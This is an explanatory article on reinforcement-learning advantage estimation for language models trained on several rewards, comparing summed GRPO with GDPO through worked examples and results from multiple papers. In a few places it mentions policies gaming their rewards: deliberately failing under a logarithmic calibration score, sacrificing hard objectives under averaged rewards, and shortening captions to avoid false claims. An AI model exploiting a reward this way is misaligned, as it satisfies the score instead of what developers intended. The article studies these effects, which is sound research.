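# Separate advantages for separate parts of a language model's output when training on several rewards

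## What is an advantage, and why can one number for a whole response mislead?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from scores on its own writing. The model answers a prompt several times, a program or a judging model scores the answers, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better-scoring text more likely. For a maths problem, the score might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers now often want a correct answer in a format that other software can read, along with an honest statement of how sure the model is, and they score each criterion separately.

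The usual method adds the scores and uses the total to adjust every word of the response. A sentence can then gain or lose probability because of something elsewhere in the text. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a response a score should reinforce or discourage. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, collected 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 on credit assignment for language models alone.

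### The policy-gradient update

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one. The policy is the rule that turns the text so far into these probabilities. A rollout is one complete response drawn from the policy during training, and a reward is the score that a verifier (a program or judging model) gives the rollout for one criterion.

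In Zhang's formulation, each token is an action, and the reward arrives only after the last one. Solving an easy school problem takes about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics competition, so a single score at the end has to guide thousands of choices.

Training aims to raise the expected reward J. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the direction in which to move the parameters θ:

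$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} are the tokens before it. π_θ is the probability the policy gave that token, and the gradient of its logarithm is the change in the parameters that would make the token more likely in that context. The sum over t appears because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

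The remaining term, A_t, is the advantage. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, explains that it multiplies the gradient of its token, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect.

An advantage is a reward minus a baseline, which is the reward one would have expected anyway. Suppose every response to some prompt earns either 10 or 11. An update using these raw rewards would push the probability of every sampled token up strongly, and only the small difference between the pushes would distinguish the better responses from the worse ones. With a baseline of 10.5, the advantages become −0.5 and +0.5, so the update pushes the worse responses down and the better ones up. Subtracting a baseline does not bias the update, provided that the baseline does not depend on the token being sampled. The probabilities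 at each step must sum to one, so a push of equal strength on whichever token is sampled cancels out on average.

### GRPO

Before 2024, the standard algorithm for this work was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network that predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come. Each token can therefore have its own advantage. The second network is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well because the only reward normally comes at the final token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and takes its baseline from other responses to the same prompt.

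1. Sample a group of G responses to one prompt from the current policy. The *DeepSeekMath* team used 64 per question with a 7-billion-parameter model.
2. Score each response, which gives rewards R_1 to R_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Use the result as the advantage of every token in that response.

Steps 3 and 4 together are normalisation:

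$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The advantage then enters an objective that GRPO takes over from PPO almost unchanged. Token t of response i contributes the term

$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}},\qquad \bar\rho_{i,t}=\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)$$

The objective averages these terms over each response and then over the group:

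$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{1}{G}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\big(L_{i,1}+L_{i,2}+\dots+L_{i,T_i}\big)\Big]$$

T_i is the number of tokens in response i. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It starts at 1 and drifts as training takes more steps on the same batch of responses. Clipping limits this drift, with the range set by the constant ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token was sampled with probability 0.10, a positive advantage stops pushing the probability up once it passes 0.12, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it falls below 0.08. The part weighted by β penalizes moving away from a fixed reference copy of the model, and many later versions omit it. Clipping can stop the push on a token but can't reverse it. The sign of A_i sets the direction of the push, and all tokens in response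 i share the same A_i.

Some researchers object to dividing by the standard deviation in step 4. If seven of eight responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples every advantage. If four are correct, it is 0.5, and the division only doubles them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats the larger increase on prompts where nearly all responses get the same result as a flaw. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduces a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes both the division and the factor 1/T_i, which makes the penalty on each token smaller when a wrong response is longer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a reason to keep the division, which is that it also increases the advantages more in a group with one success among many failures, and that success may be the most useful response in the batch.

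With one advantage per response, GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter *DeepSeekMath* model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The *DeepSeekMath* paper also describes a finer version, in which a trained reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. The finer version did better in a comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it needs a model that can score single steps, and the version with one advantage per response became more widely used. Zhang calls that simpler version a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs.

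### Four responses and two rewards

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) studies a case with a second reward. The policy first solves a maths problem and then states its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1, that the solution is right. The solution and the confidence report sit between tags, so each is a block, a part of the output with known boundaries. Correctness c is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. The second reward, for calibration, is −(q − c)², the Brier score with its sign reversed. It is 0 for full confidence in a correct solution and −1 for full confidence in a wrong one.

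Suppose that the policy produces the following group of four. The last column is the summed reward minus the group's mean of 0.23.

| Response | c | q | Calibration reward | Sum | Centred sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.99 | +0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | +0.52 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −1.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.24 |

Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.70, would give 1.08, 0.74, −1.48 and −0.34. This changes the size of the numbers but not their signs, so the centred sums are enough here. Pavlenko and colleagues also train without the division.

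The single number does no harm for responses 1 and 3. Response 1 is correct and confident, and response 3 is wrong and confident, so in each case the number pushes both blocks in the right direction.

Response 4 has a wrong solution, but its reported confidence of 0.1 is close to the best the policy could have written after that solution. GRPO applies the response's advantage of −0.24 to every token, so the update makes "0.1" less likely after a wrong solution of this kind. Response 2 shows a milder form of the same problem. Its solution is correct, but the policy reported a confidence of only 0.5, which reduced its calibration reward by 0.25, compared with 0.01 for response 1. The tokens of "0.5" still receive an advantage of +0.52 because the solution was correct.

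One could conclude that adding the rewards was a mistake in the first place. As a goal, the sum is sound. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed this very reward and proved that its optimum is both accurate and calibrated. Let p be the chance that an answer is right. The expected total is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

For a given p this is highest at q = p, where it comes to p². That grows with p, so the best the policy can do is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chances. (The choice of penalty matters. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, totals 0, while a fifty-fifty answer with an honest 0.5 totals about −0.19. The policy would do better by failing on purpose.)

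The sum also trains well enough in practice. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a modified GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% with the correctness reward alone. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

A policy can learn calibration even though individual updates can punish a well-calibrated report, because the effect of the correctness reward on the confidence tokens averages out. The policy writes its confidence after the solution, when correctness can no longer change. The correctness reward is therefore the same whatever confidence the policy reports, so it acts like a baseline for those tokens, and its effects cancel over many rollouts. Within any one group of four, or even 64, they don't cancel exactly,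 which leaves noise in the update.

The calibration reward's effect on the solution tokens, however, need not average out to zero. This reward depends on the solution, because the solution determines whether the stated confidence is right.

### Combining rewards and locating credit

The problem with response 4 may be that the two rewards have the wrong relative weights, or that they are applied to the wrong tokens. These causes are easy to confuse.

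The weights depend first on scale. In the example, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.50 within the group and the calibration reward has one of 0.33, so correctness affects the sum more, though nobody chose that ratio. The imbalance is larger in other tasks. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes summing all the rewards and applying GRPO to the total (summed GRPO) as the common practice. In the paper's tool-calling task, where a model learns to call outside software, the format reward is 0 or 1 and the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3. Unless someone adjusts the rewards, going from the lowest to the highest correctness reward changes the total six times as much as going from the lowest to the highest format reward.

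Changing the reward weights cannot give both blocks of response 4 the right advantage, because they share one number, and the solution needs a negative advantage while the confidence report needs a positive one. Multiplying the calibration reward in the example by ten changes the centred sums to 3.10, 0.70, −5.90 and 2.10. Response 4 then has a positive advantage, so the update reinforces its wrong solution along with its good confidence report. With a multiplier of about 1.9, its advantage is zero, and the response provides no training signal for either block.

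This second fault, a reward reaching tokens that had no part in it, occurs whenever a verifier checks only part of the output. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a response in which every tool-call argument is correct but a required tag around the reasoning is missing. The format penalty applies equally to the correct arguments and to the place where the tag should have been. Longer outputs contain more of these unrelated tokens. Zhang cites a setup for software-engineering agents that averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, where a wrong tool call on the third turn can give the same penalty to dozens of sound actions after it.

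Applying each reward only to its own tokens would not remove the need to weight the rewards. One of Zhai and colleagues' training tasks is writing database queries, with one reward for a query that runs and another for a query that returns the right result. Both rewards depend on the text of the query. When two rewards apply to the same token, their relative size still determines whether that token becomes more or less likely. Even when they apply to different tokens, every token's gradient changes the same parameters, so a reward with large advantages can outweigh one with small advantages.

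The remedies differ in the same way. GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, but still gives every token of the response the same total. Pavlenko and colleagues give each block an advantage from its own reward, which raises the question of what baseline a confidence report's reward should be compared with.

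## What is lost when rewards are added before they are normalised?

Summed GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. In the January 2026 paper that introduced GDPO, Liu and colleagues argued that this order loses information, because groups of responses that earned different rewards end up with identical advantages. They call this effect reward collapse.

### Reward collapse

Liu and colleagues' smallest example has two responses to one prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first response earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, which normalisation turns into advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (They compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator. With G, the values would be −1 and +1.) If the second response earns both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2. The gap doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages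 are again −0.71 and +0.71.

GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. If only the second of two responses earns a reward, that reward contributes −0.71 to the first response's advantage and +0.71 to the second's. If the responses tie on a reward, it contributes nothing. A response that wins on both rewards therefore gets an advantage of +1.41, twice that of a response that wins on one and ties on the other.

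| Totals | Summed GRPO | Summed GRPO without the standard deviation | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The third column shows that the division causes this particular loss. Dr. GRPO drops the division, so it would distinguish the first two rows without normalising each reward separately.

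Adding the rewards together loses information in a different way, which no choice of divisor can repair. In their plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu and colleagues describe one response that is accurate but verbose and another that is brief but wrong. If accuracy and brevity each earn one point, the two responses have the same total.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, a paper on training models to caption images, give a short proof that summed GRPO can never tell such responses apart. Hold every other response in the group fixed and vary the rewards r_1 to r_K of one response, with weights w_1 to w_K. The group's mean and standard deviation then depend on that response only through its weighted total. So does its advantage:

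$$A^{\text{GRPO}} = f\Big(\sum_k w_k r_k\Big) \qquad\qquad A^{\text{separate}} = \sum_k w_k f_k(r_k)$$

When rewards are added before they are normalised, any two sets of rewards with the same weighted total give the same value of f. With separate normalisation, each reward passes through its own function f_k before the results are added, so sets with equal totals usually give different advantages.

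GDPO does not always separate responses with equal totals, even in an example that Liu and colleagues use in its favour. Three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and summed GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives no signal either, although Liu and colleagues write that its advantages would be non-zero. Each reward has non-zero advantages on its own, but the second reward is always 1 minus the first, so its normalised values are the negatives of the first's and the two cancel. This happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have the same total across a whole group. For GDPO to separate two responses with equal totals, the group must contain a response with a different total, the weights must differ, or there must be a third reward.

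### Rewards with different spreads

Normalising the total also doesn't correct for differences in spread between rewards. The resulting advantage is a sum of one term per reward, (r_k − mean of r_k) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the total. Every term has the same divisor, so a reward's influence is proportional to its own spread.

Suppose a group of four in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling task, where correctness has the wider range, gives the following results. The standard deviation is calculated with G in the denominator.

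| Response | Correctness | Format | Sum | Summed GRPO | GDPO before its last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | +1.39 | +0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.28 | −0.55 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.28 | +0.55 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −1.39 | −0.34 |

Summed GRPO ranks the responses by correctness alone. Both well-formed responses have negative advantages, so the update discourages the format the developer asked for. GDPO gives the two rewards the same spread, and response 3 gets the highest advantage, although its tool call earned only a third of the available matching points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the developer cares about format. Equal spread is also a choice of weights, but it is probably a more sensible default than a ratio that nobody chose.

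Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, point out another fault of the shared divisor. When one reward is high where the other is low, the total hardly varies, and dividing by its small standard deviation magnifies whatever difference remains. If four responses score 1, 1, 0, 0 for correctness and 0, 0.1, 1, 1 for brevity, their totals are 1, 1.1, 1 and 1. Summed GRPO gives the second response an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, although its total is only 0.1 higher. If the rewards are normalised separately, the four sums lie between −0.10 and +0.11.

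### GDPO's three steps

Write r_k^{(i,j)} for reward k of response j to prompt i. GDPO first normalises each reward within the group of G responses to the same prompt:

$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \operatorname{mean}\big(r_k^{(i,1)},\dots,r_k^{(i,G)}\big)}{\operatorname{std}\big(r_k^{(i,1)},\dots,r_k^{(i,G)}\big)}$$

It then adds the results with the developer's weights:

$$A_{\text{sum}}^{(i,j)} = w_1 A_1^{(i,j)} + \dots + w_K A_K^{(i,j)}$$

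Finally, it normalises these sums over the whole batch, which contains the groups for many prompts:

$$\hat A^{(i,j)} = \frac{A_{\text{sum}}^{(i,j)} - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}})}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}}) + \epsilon}$$

The constant ε prevents division by zero, and Â takes the place of GRPO's advantage in the clipped objective.

The last step keeps the size of the updates steady when a developer adds rewards. Each normalised reward has a standard deviation of about 1. If K of them vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of √K, which is about 1.4 for two rewards and 2.6 for seven. If they rise and fall together, the sum's standard deviation is K. Since the advantage multiplies the gradient, without this step each extra reward would make the updates larger, much as a higher learning rate would. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains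 a model to produce correct text quickly, gives the same reason for including the step.

In practice, this step only divides by one number, because the advantages in each group already average to zero. *MemCalib* (2026), a benchmark for how language-model agents use stored memories, therefore divides by the root mean square of the sums without subtracting a mean. All groups in the batch share this divisor, so a response that won on two rewards still gets twice the advantage of one that won on one. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation instead would bring back the collapse in the two-response example.

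Liu and colleagues also ran GDPO without the batch step, and some of those runs failed to converge. They don't report a run that adds the batch step to GRPO on summed rewards, so some of GDPO's lead in their main comparison could come from steadier update sizes rather than from separate normalisation.

### Tool calling

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps on 4,000 requests with known correct tool calls. The models had to put their reasoning, tool calls and reply between separate tags. The format reward checked that the required fields were present and in order, and the correctness reward compared the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with the reference. Each group had four responses. Liu and colleagues repeated each training run five times and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling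 Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool use.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | Summed GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | Summed GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | Summed GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

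Either kind of reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement over the untrained model. GDPO adds 2.6 points of accuracy to the smaller model and 1.7 to the larger one.

When the division by the standard deviation was removed, the correctness reward rose about as high during training as it did with GDPO, but the format reward never rose, and none of the test responses had the right format. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the division can make training unstable.

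The scales of the two rewards may be enough to explain it, though nobody has tested this. Before training, only about one response in twenty had the right format, so most groups of four would have contained none. When a group did contain one and its responses tied on correctness, the well-formed response would get +1.73 with the division and only +0.75 without it. In groups with widely spread correctness scores, the division instead shrinks the largest advantage, from 2.5 to 1.39 in the example above. Without the division, those groups dominate the batch, and the few groups from which the model could learn the format have little effect.

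### Maths with a length limit

The second experiment used two rewards on the same scale. A maths answer earned 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on a set of about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per group. At test time, they let the models write up to 32,000 tokens and sampled 16 answers per question. The hardest test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

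| Model | AIME accuracy: untrained | Summed GRPO | GDPO | Answers over 4,000 tokens: untrained | Summed GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On AIME, both methods left all three models less accurate than before training. Qwen3-4B lost 9.1 points with summed GRPO and 6.8 with GDPO. The length limit is the obvious cause, since most of the models' answers to these problems exceeded it before training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter run, the length reward became almost perfect within about 100 steps under either method, while the correctness reward fell. The table therefore shows how much accuracy the models lost as their answers got shorter, and they lost less with GDPO.

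Across all five maths benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than summed GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. Its models gave fewer overlong answers in all fifteen. The formulas may explain why its effect on length is more consistent. Take a group of 16 answers in which half are correct and one is too long. Under summed GRPO, the penalty for the overlong answer is 1.9 times as large as the penalty for a wrong one. Under GDPO it is 3.9 times as large, because GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which is small when nearly every answer gets the reward. The penalty for an overlong answer therefore grows as overlong answers become rarer.

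The 1.5-billion-parameter model also shows the clearest difference in stability. After about 400 steps with summed GRPO, its correctness reward began to fall and the longest response in each batch grew sharply. With GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest responses kept getting shorter. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to inaccurate advantages caused by reward collapse, but they do not measure how often advantages collapsed during that run. Unlike the tool-calling results, the maths results do not come from repeated runs.

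### Code with three rewards

In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to write programs, using 400 training steps. One reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. Another was for staying within the length limit, and the model could earn it only when the program passed every test. They trained the model with these two rewards, and then again with a third for code that ran without errors. They tested it on four sets of programming problems.

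| Test set | Pass rate, two rewards: summed GRPO | GDPO | Pass rate, three rewards: summed GRPO | GDPO | Programs with errors, three rewards: summed GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apps | 67.2% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 67.8% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% | 69.4% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Taco | 45.1% | 48.4% | 44.4% | 45.1% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

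With two rewards, training with GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points compared with GRPO on summed rewards. With three, the two methods had almost the same pass rate, but GDPO produced fewer programs with errors on every test set and 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points fewer overlong answers. Here too, GDPO helped most on the rewards that GRPO had done little to improve.

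### Are more distinct advantages better ones?

Liu and colleagues support their argument by counting how many different sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces the most, and its lead grows with the number of responses or rewards. *LightningRL* reports a related result: separate normalisation substantially reduces the share of response pairs within a group whose advantages are nearly equal.

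These counts do not show that the extra distinctions are useful, because adding a small random number to every reward would also make every advantage distinct without teaching the policy anything.

There is also a case for treating equal totals equally. If the developer's goal is the sum of the rewards, two responses with the same sum are equally good by the developer's own standard, and Ye and colleagues' proof shows only that summed GRPO respects it. When GDPO separates them, it does so by how rare each success was within the group. Suppose that three of four responses have the right format and two are correct:

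| Response | Format | Correct | Summed GRPO | GDPO before its last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.58 |

GDPO discourages the correct but badly formatted response more than the wrong but well-formatted ones, although the developer never asked for that ranking. This happens because fewer responses in this group failed on format than on correctness. The ranking would reverse if three responses had been correct and two well formatted. GDPO effectively divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation, so the weights change from prompt to prompt and during training.

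If distinctness explained GDPO's lead, the lead should grow with the number of rewards. The coding experiment shows little sign of this, and comparisons by Zhai and colleagues show even less. They ran summed GRPO and GDPO as baselines for their own method, which directs each reward to particular tokens, and they report the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Task | Rewards per prompt | Model | Summed GRPO | GDPO |
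| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing database queries | 3 | 3B | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 67.3 ± 1.7 |
| Writing database queries | 3 | 7B | 70.9 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.3 |
| Following instructions | 5 to 13 | 4B | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 61.4 ± 0.8 |
| Following instructions | 5 to 13 | 7B | 56.5 ± 0.6 | 56.7 ± 0.8 |

The instruction-following prompts had the most rewards, one for each constraint in the prompt, and GDPO gained the least on them. Both gains are well within the variation between runs. All the rewards in this table are 0 or 1, so GDPO had no difference in scale to correct, which may partly explain why the gains are small.

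### Other comparisons

Zhai and colleagues also repeated the tool-calling task with models of the same two sizes. On the benchmark's synthetic test cases, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 78.0% with summed GRPO and 79.3% with GDPO. On user-contributed cases, it scored 64.8% with summed GRPO and 67.1% with GDPO, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points for GDPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO was 0.6 points ahead on the synthetic cases and 0.5 points behind on the user-contributed ones.

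The clearer difference was in speed. The smaller model reached a format reward of 0.8 after a median of 19 steps with GDPO and 34 with summed GRPO. This fits the view that GDPO mainly helps a reward whose small range would otherwise give it little influence.

The two groups' absolute scores are surprisingly different. With summed GRPO, Liu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 37.9% on the synthetic cases, about half of what Zhai and colleagues reached with the same algorithm, although the untrained models had scored within four points of each other. The groups used different versions of the benchmark and may have scored it differently. Even so, the gap is many times larger than any difference between GRPO and GDPO, and a gain over a weak baseline might disappear if the baseline were better tuned.

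Ye and colleagues report the largest gain from separate normalisation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with three rewards, for the accuracy of a caption's claims, its coverage of a reference caption, and the quality of its writing. On DCScore, a measure of how correct and complete captions are, the model scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 after training with separate normalisation, and 38.0 after training with summed GRPO. The model trained with summed GRPO also scored lower than the untrained model on the paper's two other benchmarks.

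Its captions had shrunk from an average length of 131 to 96. A model can avoid false claims by writing very short captions, and separate normalisation evidently didn't prevent this by itself. When Ye and colleagues used it without their rule on caption length, the average length fell to 81 and DCScore fell to 39.0.

Chen and colleagues trained vision-language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to extract a small graph of facts from an image and answer questions from it. They report an average gain of 2 percentage points from GDPO. They also report that rewards stayed steady under GDPO but mostly fell sharply near the end of training under GRPO. The gain depended heavily on the model's earlier fine-tuning. On a benchmark of maths problems with diagrams, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.0 points from GDPO when that fine-tuning used only correct explanations, but 0.1 when it also used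 explanations of why wrong answers fail. Chen and colleagues used one random seed and leave it to later work to establish whether separate normalisation caused the steadier training.

In these papers, GDPO's lead over summed GRPO tends to be largest in runs where summed GRPO broke down and smallest where it trained normally. This suggests that GDPO is more useful as protection against a bad mix of rewards than as a general improvement.

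Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, found a case in which it gave no such protection. Their models propose changes to a drug-like molecule that should improve some properties and preserve others. The properties have very different scales, which is the situation in which separate normalisation ought to help most. The measure is the share of test molecules for which a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model succeeded:

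| Way of combining the properties | Summed GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| A formula that emphasises the worst property | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| The same, with every property rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 48.9% | 47.0% |

The model's success rate was 33.7% before reinforcement learning. With a plain average, both methods lowered it, and GDPO lowered it a lot. Gao and colleagues' explanation is that averaging lets the policy improve the easy properties and sacrifice the rest, and separate normalisation doesn't prevent this. The formulas in their main text also leave out GDPO's batch step, so they may not have tested the full method. The choice of formula and scale changed the success rate by 25 to 38 points, while with a good choice the two methods were within 2 points of each other. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with the full set-up, GDPO led by 3.1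 points on familiar combinations of properties and trailed by 1.6 on new ones.

### Adoption

Liu and colleagues released versions of GDPO for three widely used training libraries, and several groups soon applied it to tasks with many rewards. *AesCode* (2026), on generating code that matches a visual design, uses seven rewards and averages the advantages of those that apply to a given response. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that runs several searches at once.

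*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a model that reviews the behaviour of AI agents for safety problems. The model must identify how an agent failed, what harm could result and where the risk came from, and it gets a separate 0-or-1 reward for each. The developers chose GDPO because many responses get only some of these right, and a summed reward can hide which ones. They also keep any group of responses in which at least one reward varies, even if the totals are equal.

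Other researchers have modified the method. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) lists six related methods from the same year, most of which change how much each normalised reward counts. One gives less weight to rewards that are already close to their maximum.

There is less evidence of GDPO being used to train very large models, even at NVIDIA, where Liu and colleagues developed it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time. The company's guide to the later stages of that model's training names GRPO as the algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the model card for NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 lightning* does the same for training across maths, code, science and other tasks. If each of those tasks gives a response only one reward, separate normalisation would make no difference, and switching to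 GDPO would only add the batch step.

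## When does normalising each reward separately cause new problems?

GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group, so the rewards' effective weights change from group to group. Nobody chooses these changes, and they can be large.

### The weights hidden in the divisor

Suppose that a fraction p of the responses in a group earn a reward worth 0 or 1. The standard deviation, with G in the denominator, is √(p(1 − p)), so normalisation gives these advantages:

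$$A_{\text{success}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\qquad\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

In a group of 16 they come to:

| Responses that earn the reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

If half the group scores 0.99 on a reward and half scores 1.00, the advantages are −1 and +1, just as they would be for scores of 0 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

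With large groups, the average update from a reward is the gradient of its expected value, divided by the reward's standard deviation. For a 0-or-1 reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses succeed and 0.24 when one in 16 succeeds or one in 16 fails. An increase of one percentage point in the success rate therefore counts about twice as much at either extreme as in the middle.

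The extra weight helps when successes are rare. If only one response in 16 has the right format, the policy can learn the format only from that response, which gets a large positive advantage. Rare failures make the extra weight riskier, because if a verifier wrongly rejects one good response in 16, that response gets an advantage of −3.87.

Rewards on a continuous scale have a further problem. They rarely tie exactly, so normalisation can magnify tiny differences between responses. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. One reward is nearly saturated, meaning that almost every response scores close to the maximum, and normalisation stretches its remaining variation of ±0.05 to ±1.41. The other reward is informative, and its normalised value for the best response is +1.73. If that response is at −0.05 on the saturated reward, its sum is +0.32. A response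 that failed on the informative reward but is at +0.05 on the saturated one gets +0.84, so noise has reversed their order.

### Why an easy reward still wins

GDPO makes the advantages of different rewards similar in size, but one reward may still be much easier to increase than another. In Liu and colleagues' maths runs, the length reward was easier to increase. A policy can probably shorten most of its answers with one general change in behaviour, whereas answering more problems correctly takes different improvements for different problems.

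Lowering the weight on the easy reward, the obvious correction, may have little effect unless the reduction is large. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with GDPO and 0.4 with summed GRPO. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

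The divisor may explain part of this. When half of 16 answers are correct and one is overlong, GDPO with a length weight of 0.5 penalises the overlong answer by 1.94, almost twice the penalty for a wrong answer. At a weight of 0.25, the two penalties are about equal. But summed GRPO magnifies a rare failure much less, and changing the weight had just as little effect on it. A smaller weight slows the push towards short answers, but the push continues until nearly all answers are short, unless shortening them reduces correctness enough to stop it.

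Liu and colleagues had more success with a conditioned reward, which pays for staying within the length limit only if the answer is also correct. The AIME results for the same 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Summed GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
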